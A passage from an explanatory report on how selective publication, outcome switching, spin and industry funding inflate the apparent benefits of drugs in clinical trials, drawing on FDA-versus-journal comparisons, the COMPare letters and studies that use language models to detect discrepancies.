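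| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged 38 of all 74 (51%) to be positive.

Turner's team also calculated the drugs' average effect size by meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise trials. The average was 0.31 using the FDA's results for all the trials and 0.41 using the results that the articles put first, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

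Unpublished trials seem to account for more than half of the increase. Using only the FDA's figures, Turner and colleagues found an average effect of 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Dropping the unpublished trials raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The remaining rise to 0.41 comes from articles that reported a better result than the FDA had for the same trial.

The unpublished trials were nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153. Some of them may have appeared in articles that covered several trials, which Turner's team did not count. The comparison can't show whether companies held the trials back or journals rejected them.

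### Four newer antidepressants

In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis with the four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 (desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine). The files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA had again judged half of the trials positive. Journal articles matched the FDA's verdict for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they matched it for 4 of 37 negative trials (11%), by a slightly revised count.

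Of the other eight negative trials, six were unpublished and two had appeared only in a paper that pooled trial results and presented a significant combined result first. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an inflation of 0.05, half the earlier figure of 0.10.

Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone. The FDA knew of seven trials of this drug, five of which had failed, but journal readers could find only the two successful ones. A later review called the five failed trials "astonishingly unfavorable". Vilazodone's effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's files and 0.28 in the journals. Among the other drugs, 7 of the 10 negative trials were transparently reported, as was every trial of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. With so few drugs, the way one drug's trials are reported can change the overall result a great deal.

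The inflation disappeared when Turner's team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, which gave an effect size of 0.33 from both sources. But this restriction excluded all five unpublished vilazodone trials, because none of them tested a clearly approved dose. The FDA also chooses which doses to approve partly by which ones succeeded in trials, so this analysis removes many of the failures that the comparison is meant to detect.

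More open reporting probably explains part of the improvement. The newer trials were also larger, with a median of 440 patients compared with 148 in the older ones, and larger trials reduce the inflation even if companies publish as selectively as before.

### How missing trials raise an average

Suppose companies test an invented drug with a true effect size of 0.25 in 1,000 trials, each with about 90 patients per group. Chance makes the trial results vary around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.15, called the standard error. A trial shows a significant benefit if its result is above 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.29, and about 385 of the trials will pass that threshold. The companies publish all of these and a third of the rest.

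| Trials | Number | Average effect size | Number published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 385 | 0.399 | 385 |
| No significant benefit | 615 | 0.157 | 205 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.25 | 590 |

The average published effect is (385 × 0.399 + 205 × 0.157) / 590, or about 0.31. The share of positive trials rises from 38.5% to 65% (385 out of 590). Every published figure is accurate, but the drug looks about a quarter more effective than it is. Selective publication distorts the share of positive trials much more than the effect size, as it did for the real antidepressants.

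With 200 patients per group, the standard error falls to 0.10 and about 71% of trials show a significant benefit. If the companies keep the same publishing habits, the average published effect is about 0.28, so the inflation roughly halves even though the companies are no more open. Larger trials could therefore explain some of the fall in effect size inflation that Turner's team found, but they can't explain why more of the negative trials were reported as negative.

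The share of failed trials that get published matters even more when a drug does nothing. With 90 patients per group, if companies publish the few trials that succeed by chance and a third of the rest, the drug's average published effect size is only about 0.02. If they publish only the successes, it is 0.35, which is higher than the FDA's figure for the older antidepressants.

### Other psychiatric drugs

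Researchers have used the FDA's files in the same way for several other groups of psychiatric drugs.

| Drugs | Trials | Unpublished | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants for depression | 74 | 23 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Newer antidepressants for depression | 30 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Antidepressants for anxiety disorders | 57 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Schizophrenia drugs | 24 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
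| Slow-release alprazolam for panic disorder | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) examined eight schizophrenia drugs. The drugs' apparent benefit was inflated by only 8%, which could be chance. These drugs beat placebo more clearly than antidepressants do, so their makers had fewer failed trials to leave out. The four unpublished trials still had a much lower average effect than the published ones (0.23 against 0.47).

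One of those four trials compared ziprasidone with placebo and with haloperidol, a much older drug, in more than 400 patients. All three doses of ziprasidone beat placebo, but patients on ziprasidone did significantly worse than those on haloperidol on four of the five scales in the FDA's comparison. The result contributed to the FDA's initial refusal to approve ziprasidone in 1998. Leaving out this trial did little to inflate ziprasidone's effect against placebo, but it kept useful information from doctors choosing between the two drugs.

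For anxiety disorders, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Review identifies reporting bias in anxiety disorder trials* reports that 40 of 41 positive trials and 9 of 16 negative ones were published. The drugs' apparent benefit was inflated by 15%, which again could be due to chance.

*Unpublished trials of alprazolam XR and their influence on its apparent efficacy* (Ahn-Horst and Turner, 2023) examined a slow-release form of the tranquilliser Xanax. The FDA judged only one of the drug's five trials positive, but journals published three, all presented as successes. The published effect size was 42% higher than the FDA's, although both estimates are very imprecise because there were so few trials. The FDA also applied a strict standard. It counted one trial as a failure even though the drug had beaten placebo on five of seven primary outcomes.

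### Reboxetine and oseltamivir

Missing data changed the verdict on the antidepressant reboxetine. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010) covers 13 trials with 4,098 patients, and the data on 74% of the patients were unpublished. In the full data, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than patients on placebo, and were less likely to recover than patients on the most common type of antidepressant. The published data had overstated the drug's benefit over placebo by up to 115% and understated its harms. The reviewers called it "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant". According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, Pfizer, the manufacturer, gave the full study reports to IQWiG, Germany's drug-assessment institute, only after an intense public debate.

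The influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) is harder to judge. McGauran and colleagues note that only two of the ten company trials behind an influential early analysis had appeared in journals. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) describe failing to get the full reports from the manufacturer, Roche. Researchers later obtained them, and *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014) gives the results. Adults on the drug began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner than adults on placebo but were no less likely to go into hospital.

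There is little dispute that oseltamivir shortens the illness. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a Roche-funded meta-analysis that also found a reduction of about a day. The benefit appeared only in patients with laboratory-confirmed infection, so the average reduction depends on whether researchers include people who turned out not to have influenza.

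The unpublished trials of oseltamivir looked good for the drug on hospital admissions. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, combined 15 trials, eight of which they knew only from unpublished Roche reports. Across all 15, the risk of admission on oseltamivir was 0.79 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.29), but in Roche's own trials it was 0.50 times (0.25 to 0.97). The lower figure could be an artefact of how Roche confirmed infections, since the drug may suppress the antibodies it tested for. When Hanula's team counted all the patients in Roche's trials, infected or not, the figure was 0.68 and no longer statistically significant. Still, a company may leave a trial unpublished for reasons other than a bad result.

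### Non-publication across medicine

Researchers have found selective reporting in many areas of medicine besides psychiatry. McGauran's team collected examples from 40 conditions and about 50 treatments, but a collection of known cases can't show how common the problem is.

Estimates of the overall publication rate depend on which trials the researchers start from. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* reports that 61% of the trials behind all new types of drug the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002 had an article of their own. IQWiG's staff found a journal publication for 72% of the 268 studies in their drug assessments from 2006 to early 2011. Among the registered Chinese drug trials described earlier, the figure was 53%.

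Overall, roughly a quarter to a half of drug trials have had no journal article of their own, and failed trials are more likely to lack one, as in the Barcelona cohort. Most of these figures come from trials more than ten years old. Turner's 2022 paper cites several studies that found improvement since then, including one of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. But that study looked only at "pivotal" trials, a label often given to trials after they have succeeded.

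The FDA comparisons probably miss some of the worst cases, because they leave out drugs that companies abandoned after failed trials. They also leave out trials that companies run after approval, often to compare their drug with a competitor's.

### Harms

There is no figure for harms comparable to the 32% for antidepressants' benefits. Turner's comparisons measured only how well the drugs worked. A trial usually has one or two primary outcomes for benefit, but there may be dozens of side effects, many too rare for one trial to measure well. An article can also report a trial but leave out its side effects.

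IQWiG's staff compared how completely different documents from the same set of drug assessments reported 12 items, including the primary outcome and adverse events. Companies' full study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, and journal articles on 46%. These figures measure completeness rather than bias, because articles are much shorter than study reports and may omit favorable results too.

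Individual cases suggest that the omissions often favour the drug. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an article arguing for full disclosure, reports of antidepressant trials recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts as "treatment failures" or "drop-outs", as well as "emotional lability", the label mentioned earlier. McGauran's team include weight gain on quetiapine, a schizophrenia drug, among their cases. The full reports on oseltamivir also gave a clearer picture of its side effects. The drug caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults treated for influenza. Among people taking it to prevent influenza, about one extra person in 94 had a psychiatric side effect, although that estimate is very uncertain.

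A modest overestimate of a drug's benefit can matter more if the reader also underestimates its harm, because the two errors add up.

### Results that appear late

Time-lag bias has the same effect as publication bias while it lasts. Suppose companies eventually publish every trial of the invented drug, but after two years journals have printed all the significant results and only a third of the others. Doctors would see an effect size of 0.31 at two years and 0.25 once all the trials were published, and many would have formed their prescribing habits in the meantime.

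There is less evidence on delayed trials than on missing ones. In the Barcelona cohort, negative trials took about a year longer than positive ones to appear. McGauran's team cite 13 trials of HIV drugs that had gone unpublished for more than three years. These trials show that long delays happen, but not that unfavourable results cause them.

Unfavorable results may have delayed the publication of trials of the schizophrenia drug iloperidone. Its makers ran three trials between 1998 and 2001, and the FDA initially judged only one of them positive. All three were published in a single article in 2008, at least seven years after they ran. A successful fourth trial ran in 2005 and was also published in 2008, a delay of about three years. But the FDA had told the company in 2001 that it needed another positive trial, and the company may have felt little urgency to write up trials of a drug whose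 approval had stalled.

Vortioxetine shows no such pattern. By the end of 2013, the year the FDA approved it, three of its four negative trials had been published, compared with only two of its five positive ones. Measuring any delay would require the dates when the trials ended, but the drug's makers did not hold back all the negative results until after the launch.

### Whether a small inflation matters

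An inflation of 0.05 may be too small to change how doctors treat patients. On the 100-point pain scale used for the invented knee tablet, where the standard deviation was 20 points, it amounts to one point. Even the older antidepressants' inflation of 0.10 would be only two points, and a doctor willing to prescribe a drug with an effect size of 0.41 might well prescribe it at 0.31. All 12 of those antidepressants still beat placebo when Turner's team combined the FDA's results. In an interview, *Understanding Antidepressant Research*, Turner (2009) explained that a trial without a significant result doesn't show that a drug is useless, because in almost every trial patients on the drug did at least slightly better than patients on placebo.

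Selective publication inflates the apparent benefit of some antidepressants more than others. In the journals, sertraline had an effect size of 0.42 and fluoxetine 0.29, but in the FDA's files both had 0.26. According to *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, 60% of sertraline's trials were unpublished and none of fluoxetine's were. A doctor who chose sertraline because it looked stronger would have been responding mostly to differences in reporting.

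Readers could not have spotted this from the articles alone. A common check for missing trials is the funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its precision, which tends to look lopsided if small unfavourable trials are missing. The plots of the published antidepressant trials did not look lopsided for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 trials were missing.

The inflation also matters more when a drug's benefits barely outweigh its harms. Ahn-Horst and Turner make this argument about alprazolam, which has safer alternatives and belongs to a class of drugs involved in nearly 14% of fatal opioid overdoses in the United States. An effect size of 0.33 might not justify the risk even if 0.47 would.

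Researchers planning new trials need accurate effect sizes too. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.41, they need about 93 patients per group. If the true effect size is 0.31, a trial of that size has about a 56% chance of detecting it, and its patients will have joined a study that was too small.

It is less clear how much the inflation has changed what doctors prescribe. The anxiety study's researchers wrote that it "likely impacts clinicians' perceptions" of the drugs (Medical Xpress, 2015), but they had not measured prescribing. Releasing the missing data does not always change official advice, either. After researchers made 107 full study reports on influenza drugs public in April 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend oseltamivir, according to Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM). Experts in CIDRAP's *Experts say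 recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices* responded similarly to a newer analysis of 73 influenza trials. One accepted that the benefit for deaths and hospital admissions was still somewhat unclear, but pointed to supportive evidence from observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care.

Governments spent heavily on oseltamivir long before the full trial reports came out. *Lack of transparency in clinical trials* reports that Colombia spent about $16 million in 2009 on more than a million doses, most of which expired unused. A stockpile is a kind of insurance, so unused doses don't prove that the purchase was a mistake. But health agencies had recommended stockpiling without reviewing the full trial data, which left buyers unable to judge its value properly.

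## How are outcomes changed or presented to make a trial look better?

Authors can make a trial look better without altering any data, by changing which outcomes they report, how they define them or how they describe the results. This may be why some articles on the older antidepressants showed a larger benefit than the FDA had found in the same trials. Undeclared changes to outcomes are common even in leading journals, but many do not favour the treatment.

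### Ways to change an outcome

Suppose the invented knee tablet fails on its primary outcome, average pain at eight weeks, and the company wants to make the trial look better. The trial's secondary outcomes include walking distance, sleep, and the share of patients whose pain falls by at least half.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Dropping a planned outcome | The article leaves out walking distance, which got slightly worse on the tablet. |
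| Promoting a secondary outcome | The article calls sleep the primary outcome and lists pain among the secondary ones. |
| Adding an outcome after seeing the data | Staff notice that patients on the tablet took fewer painkillers, and the article presents this as a planned measure. |
| Changing the time point | The article reports pain at four weeks, when the tablet was ahead of placebo. |
| Changing the cut-off | The article counts patients whose pain fell by 30%, because the tablet did no better than placebo at 50%. |
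| Publishing one trial several times | The company publishes the whole trial, then publishes the German patients' results as if they came from a new one. |

Authors sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, for example if new evidence shows that a scale is unreliable. CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, allows changes after a trial has started if the authors declare and explain them. A change counts as outcome switching only if the authors don't tell readers about it.

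A vague register entry such as "pain" can let a company choose which result to report. If the company measures pain on two scales at four visits and can report either the final score or the change from the start, it has 16 possible results (2 × 4 × 2). Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, checked 538 outcomes that sponsors had registered in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that only 12.8% were completely defined.

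Publishing a trial more than once misleads readers by making the same patients look like new evidence. Suppose two equally large trials of the tablet find effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.10, which average 0.25. If the first trial is published twice and a reviewer mistakes it for two trials, the average rises to 0.30 (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.10, divided by three). Separate articles can be legitimate, for instance when the later one reports a longer follow-up and cites the original. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) studied a sample of 102 published Danish trials in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* and found that 15 had more than one article.

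### The arithmetic of testing several outcomes

If a trial tests eight unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a drug that does nothing has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false positive. With ten outcomes, the chance is 40%, as noted earlier.

Some of those false positives would favour placebo. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), counts only errors in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5% chance on each outcome. The risk of at least one such error is then 18% for eight outcomes and about 22% for ten. Outcomes are often correlated, since people in less pain usually sleep better, and this lowers the risk somewhat.

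A statistical correction makes each test stricter so that the overall risk of a false positive stays near 5%. The simplest, the Bonferroni method, divides 5% by the number of tests. With eight outcomes, each needs a P value below 0.00625, and the overall risk falls to 4.9%. But the trial is then more likely to miss a real benefit. The earlier knee trial with 200 patients in each group had a P value of about 0.012, which passes the usual test but fails the corrected one.

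Companies can avoid this loss by testing outcomes in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first failure. If the knee tablet does nothing, the company tests sleep only in the 5% of cases where the pain test has already given a false positive, so the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%.

Both methods depend on a plan made in advance. Study 329 tested at least 27 outcomes. If researchers test 27 outcomes but report only eight, and correct for eight, the risk of at least one false positive among the 27 is about 16%. Readers can't correct for the other 19 tests if they don't know about them.

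### Danish protocols and the articles that followed

Chan's team compared the published articles on randomised trials with the protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of the 102 published trials, 82 named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article. In 51 of these (62%), the primary outcome differed between the protocol and the article.

In 26 trials the authors no longer called a planned primary outcome primary, and in 20 they omitted one. In 12 they made a non-primary outcome primary, and in 11 they added a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. Some trials had several of these changes, and none of the articles disclosed them.

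The changes are better evidence that authors disregarded their plans than that they did so to make the treatment look better. They favoured significant primary outcomes in 16 trials and nonsignificant ones in 14, while 11 trials had a mixture and 10 were unclear. Chan and colleagues suggest that authors may regard a P value of 0.06 as good enough to feature, and may want a nonsignificant result if the outcome is a side effect. They add that some protocols were too poorly written to show which outcome was primary.

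The evidence of bias is stronger for how fully the articles reported each outcome. Chan's team called an outcome fully reported if the article gave enough data for a meta-analysis. Among measures of benefit, statistically significant outcomes had 2.4 times the odds of full reporting (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). This would correspond, for example, to fully reporting 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. The odds ratio was 4.7 for harms, but this doesn't show that authors were hiding side effects, since a significant difference in harms may well count against the drug.

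Asking the authors would not have revealed much of this. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 said that their trial had no unreported outcomes, but the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. Authors who explained why they had left out measures of benefit most often cited a lack of significance, space or clinical importance.

Later researchers mostly used trial registers instead of protocols. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015) reviewed 27 such studies. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in about half of the trials that could be assessed.

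### COMPare and its 58 letters

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals would correct switched outcomes when told about them. They examined all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes reported for each trial with a protocol from before the trial began, or with the register entry if no such protocol was public. They counted openly declared changes as correct reporting. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent the journal a letter about each.

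| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |

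The 87% figure overstates the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter. Authors left out a planned primary outcome altogether in 13 trials (19%). The *BMJ*'s 25% is one outcome out of four. Goldacre's team also counted discrepancies without assessing whether they made the treatment look better.

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. The *BMJ* published both letters it received as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *Annals* put all five online and printed some of them.

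### The editors' side

The letter about a trial of nicotinamide, a vitamin that might prevent skin cancer, pointed out that the paper had not reported six of the trial's ten planned secondary outcomes. Goldacre (2016) published the replies from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *How did NEJM respond when we tried to correct 20 misreported trials?* Dan Longo, a deputy editor, wrote that the journal lacked space for every secondary outcome and that interested readers could compare the article with the trial's protocol and registry entry. In replies to later letters, editors wrote that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that needed correcting.

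A shortage of space doesn't easily explain why planned outcomes are left out, since the journal's 22 trials included 63 undeclared new outcomes and authors can put extra results in an online appendix. An editor can still reasonably decide that a minor outcome isn't worth a paragraph. But few readers will compare the reported outcomes with the planned ones, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

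The journal also told reporters that Goldacre's team had made mistakes. In one hepatitis C trial, the researchers had planned to report how many patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors said the article included this result, but they were pointing to a figure from the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre's team did know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. In both cases, authors had reported the outcome but in different words.

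Editors at *Annals* objected more broadly that investigators can't design a trial perfectly at the outset, and that planning outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". They said they asked authors to label late additions. Goldacre and colleagues agree that a change can improve a trial, and they added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun. But they declared both, whereas authors in *Annals* had declared only 6% of their new outcomes.

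### Which document counts as the plan?

Editors at *Annals* preferred protocols to register entries, which they described as often vague, outdated or wrong. *JAMA*'s editors said that the people who run the registers were mainly responsible for dealing with inaccurate entries. Goldacre's team also preferred protocols, but could find a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials, and for none of those in *Annals* or the *BMJ*. If the protocol is secret, outsiders can check only the register entry. One trial had three different sets of outcomes from about the same time, in two registers and a protocol, so its authors could have chosen whichever set fitted the results.

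The two sides also disagreed about when a plan has to be final. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed replies from the researchers whose trials they had criticised. One team argued that it had settled its outcomes before unblinding. Goldacre's team replied that, under CONSORT, authors must declare any change to outcomes made after the trial starts.

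The researchers have a point, because people can't choose an outcome for its result if they don't know the result. But readers have to trust the researchers about what they knew, and in 40 of the 69 *Lancet* trials described at the start, the sponsor could see results as they accumulated. If authors give the date of a change and the reason for it, readers can judge the change themselves.

Another team, which had measured depression and anxiety at six follow-up visits, objected that COMPare exaggerated the totals by counting each time point as a separate outcome. This is a fair criticism of the totals, since six readings on one scale are less worrying than six new scales. But researchers who can choose among six visits can still pick the most flattering one. Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters, and only eight clearly acknowledged a discrepancy.

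### Rates in recent trials

Researchers still often change a trial's primary outcome. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024, of which 69 had been registered in advance. In 24 of those 69 (35%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in what it measured, how or when. They found no substantive difference in 37, so only 28% of the whole sample had a primary outcome that a reader could confirm was registered in advance and kept.

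A higher rate of selective reporting, 53.6%, comes from *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which examined trials of AI tools in medicine. Of 1,106 completed trials, only 26 had results in both a register and a journal, which gave 28 pairs of documents to compare. The 53.6% refers to the 15 pairs in which the article gave fewer secondary outcomes than the register. Articles also gave fewer adverse events in 15 pairs, but fewer primary outcomes in only two.

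With 28 pairs, the true rate for secondary outcomes could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. He and colleagues also counted any shortfall as selective, whatever the missing results showed. In 26 of the 28 pairs, too much was missing to compare how favourable the secondary outcomes were. The study therefore shows that articles were often incomplete, which makes bias possible but doesn't prove it.

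### Measuring spin

Authors can report every planned outcome correctly and still mislead readers through spin. Researchers usually measure spin in trials that failed on their primary outcome, because a glowing summary of a failed trial is easy to recognise. They use a checklist to identify misleading statements in each article, or just in its abstract.

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three widely used categories of spin. Misleading reporting covers selective or incomplete results, such as an abstract on the knee tablet that leaves out the pain results. Misleading interpretation means drawing a conclusion that the data don't support, such as crediting the tablet with an improvement that was just as large on placebo. Misleading extrapolation would include recommending the tablet for back pain, which the trial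 did not study. Outcome switching falls under misleading reporting, so adding the rates of spin and outcome switching together would count some articles twice.

According to Ajdovec's team, audits in different medical fields have found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of failed trials. Many readers judge a study by its abstract alone, so they may never see the table that contradicts the abstract.

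These rates depend on what the checklist treats as spin. In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan examined 423 medical AI studies published in 2023, including observational studies as well as trials. In 56%, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results. In 24%, the researchers recommended using the tool in practice without having tested it on outside data in the same study.

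Other items on their list are weaker evidence. Yuan and Tan found strong statements such as "clearly shows" in 71% of the studies, but such statements are sometimes justified. They also counted qualifiers, which appeared in 48% of abstracts, but one of their examples is "might", which careful authors use to avoid overstating a result. One person did most of the coding, and a second checked only the uncertain cases.

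### Automated checks

Language models can now do much of the comparison that took COMPare's researchers hours. Ying's team used OpenAI models to compare the original and latest register entries of 150 trials, then checked the answers against human judgements. The human raters found that 19.7% of the originally planned outcomes were missing from the latest entries, and that 34.2% of the outcomes in the latest entries were new. The models correctly identified 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the new ones.

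Checking a trial cost between $0.13 and $1.80, depending on the model. At the middle price of $0.30, checking all 4,574 trials that met the team's criteria would cost less than $1,400. GPT-4o took about a minute and a half per trial, while a person needed about 27 minutes just to review its answers. The models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

Ajdovec's team tried much smaller open models that can run on a single graphics card. They gave the models pairs of outcomes, one planned and one reported, and asked whether the two matched. Judging this often takes medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" is a fair match for a particular blood sugar test, but "systolic blood pressure" does not match "blood pressure" because it is narrower.

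The best combination of three models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "no match" would have been right on 79%. The combination found 79% of the true matches, and 76% of the pairs it called matches were correct. Older, specially trained models have done better on a similar set of pairs. The small models could also explain their answers, but about one explanation in ten contained something invented.

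Spin is harder to check automatically, because the check requires judging whether the wording is fair as well as whether two outcomes match. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT models on 250 cancer trials, focusing on the conclusions, where spin is most common.

Journals could run a check like Ying's before accepting a paper, but they would also have to compare the register entries with the manuscript. Ying and colleagues compared register entries only with each other, so their method would miss an outcome that a sponsor switched only in the article.

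## Are company trials reported less fairly than academic ones?

Company trials favour the drug being tested more often than other trials do, and selective publication probably explains much of the difference. But universities also leave many trials unreported, often because nobody finds the time to write them up.

Commercial interest could drive selective publication even if companies report more of their trials than academics do, because a sponsor can publish most of its trials and still choose them by their results. People nevertheless tend to treat these findings as support for rival positions. Some blame commercial interest and argue that doctors could trust trials more if companies had less control over them. Others argue that academics have careers and favourite theories to protect, and often report less than companies do.

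### The Cochrane review

The main evidence for the first position comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

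Company studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of company studies would. The reviewers had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide for them to conclude much.

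Standard measures of trial quality don't explain the gap. Company studies did about as well as the others on how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of and whether they reported outcomes selectively. They did better on blinding, which means keeping secret who is taking which treatment.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" that company funding biases results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her claim seems too strong. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They also combined studies of many products, and companies may have had better products to test.

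Hilda Bastian also points out in PLOS Blogs' *There’s Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* that the review doesn't define sponsorship precisely. The review therefore can't show whether a company that only supplies free tablets has the same influence as one that runs the whole trial. Cochrane has not updated the review since 2017.

### Weak comparators and promising drugs

Before a trial starts, a company can make success more likely by choosing something weak to test its drug against. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. There can be good reasons for this, and the FDA recommends placebo trials for new antidepressants. But a doctor couldn't learn from a placebo trial of the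 invented knee tablet whether it works better than the painkillers already on sale.

Companies may also pay mainly for trials that are likely to succeed. Perlis and colleagues (2005) point out in *Industry Sponsorship and Financial Conflict of Interest* that a company's drug has usually shown promise in earlier trials, while academics with less money may run small pilot studies, which are less likely to produce statistically significant results.

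To separate these explanations from bias, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of treatments but had different funders. The main analysis covered 509 published trials of antidepressants and schizophrenia drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

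The difference was also large for paroxetine. In trials involving its maker, 47% of patients improved substantially on the drug and 31% on placebo. In the other trials, 25% did so on the drug and 23% on placebo.

Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved. For schizophrenia drugs alone, the difference could have been due to chance. Oostrom also found that companies test stronger drugs and compare them with weaker competitors. Both practices would inflate the difference in a simple comparison of company trials with other trials, but they can't explain a difference between trials of the same two drugs.

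However, much of Oostrom's evidence comes from comparing rival companies. Only 54 of the trials were not sponsored by the maker of a drug being tested, and most of those were government or academic studies. Among pairs of treatments with at least one such trial, the maker's involvement made a drug look 39% more effective. When Oostrom compared only company trials, the figure was 83%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that results depend on which company pays than that academics report more fairly.

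### Selective publication and spin

Oostrom estimated that the trials' length, dose, size and mix of patients explained about 4% of the difference, although the true share could be as high as 45%. Companies could also have gained an advantage from things Oostrom couldn't measure, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

Selective publication seems to matter more. A good result made publication more likely, and this link was much stronger when the drug's maker was involved. Adding 77 unpublished trials whose results were available reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.

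Oostrom had results for only 23% of a set of registered antidepressant trials, and so estimated how the effect would change if the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones already found. It fell by about 50% or 90%, depending on how many trials were missing. Nobody knows whether the missing trials resemble the others, so these estimates are rough, but they make selective publication the best-supported explanation for psychiatric drugs.

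An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), also suggested that companies were leaving trials out. Lexchin, Bero and colleagues found that company-funded research was less likely to be published than other research, but more likely to favour the sponsor. They attributed the favourable results to publication bias and unsuitable comparison treatments.

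Spin can explain favourable conclusions but not favourable results. Based on only six papers, the Cochrane review found that company studies were 0.83 times as likely as others to have conclusions that agreed with their results (0.70 to 0.98). If conclusions and results agreed in 90% of other studies, they would agree in about 75% of company studies.

### Paying for a trial and controlling it

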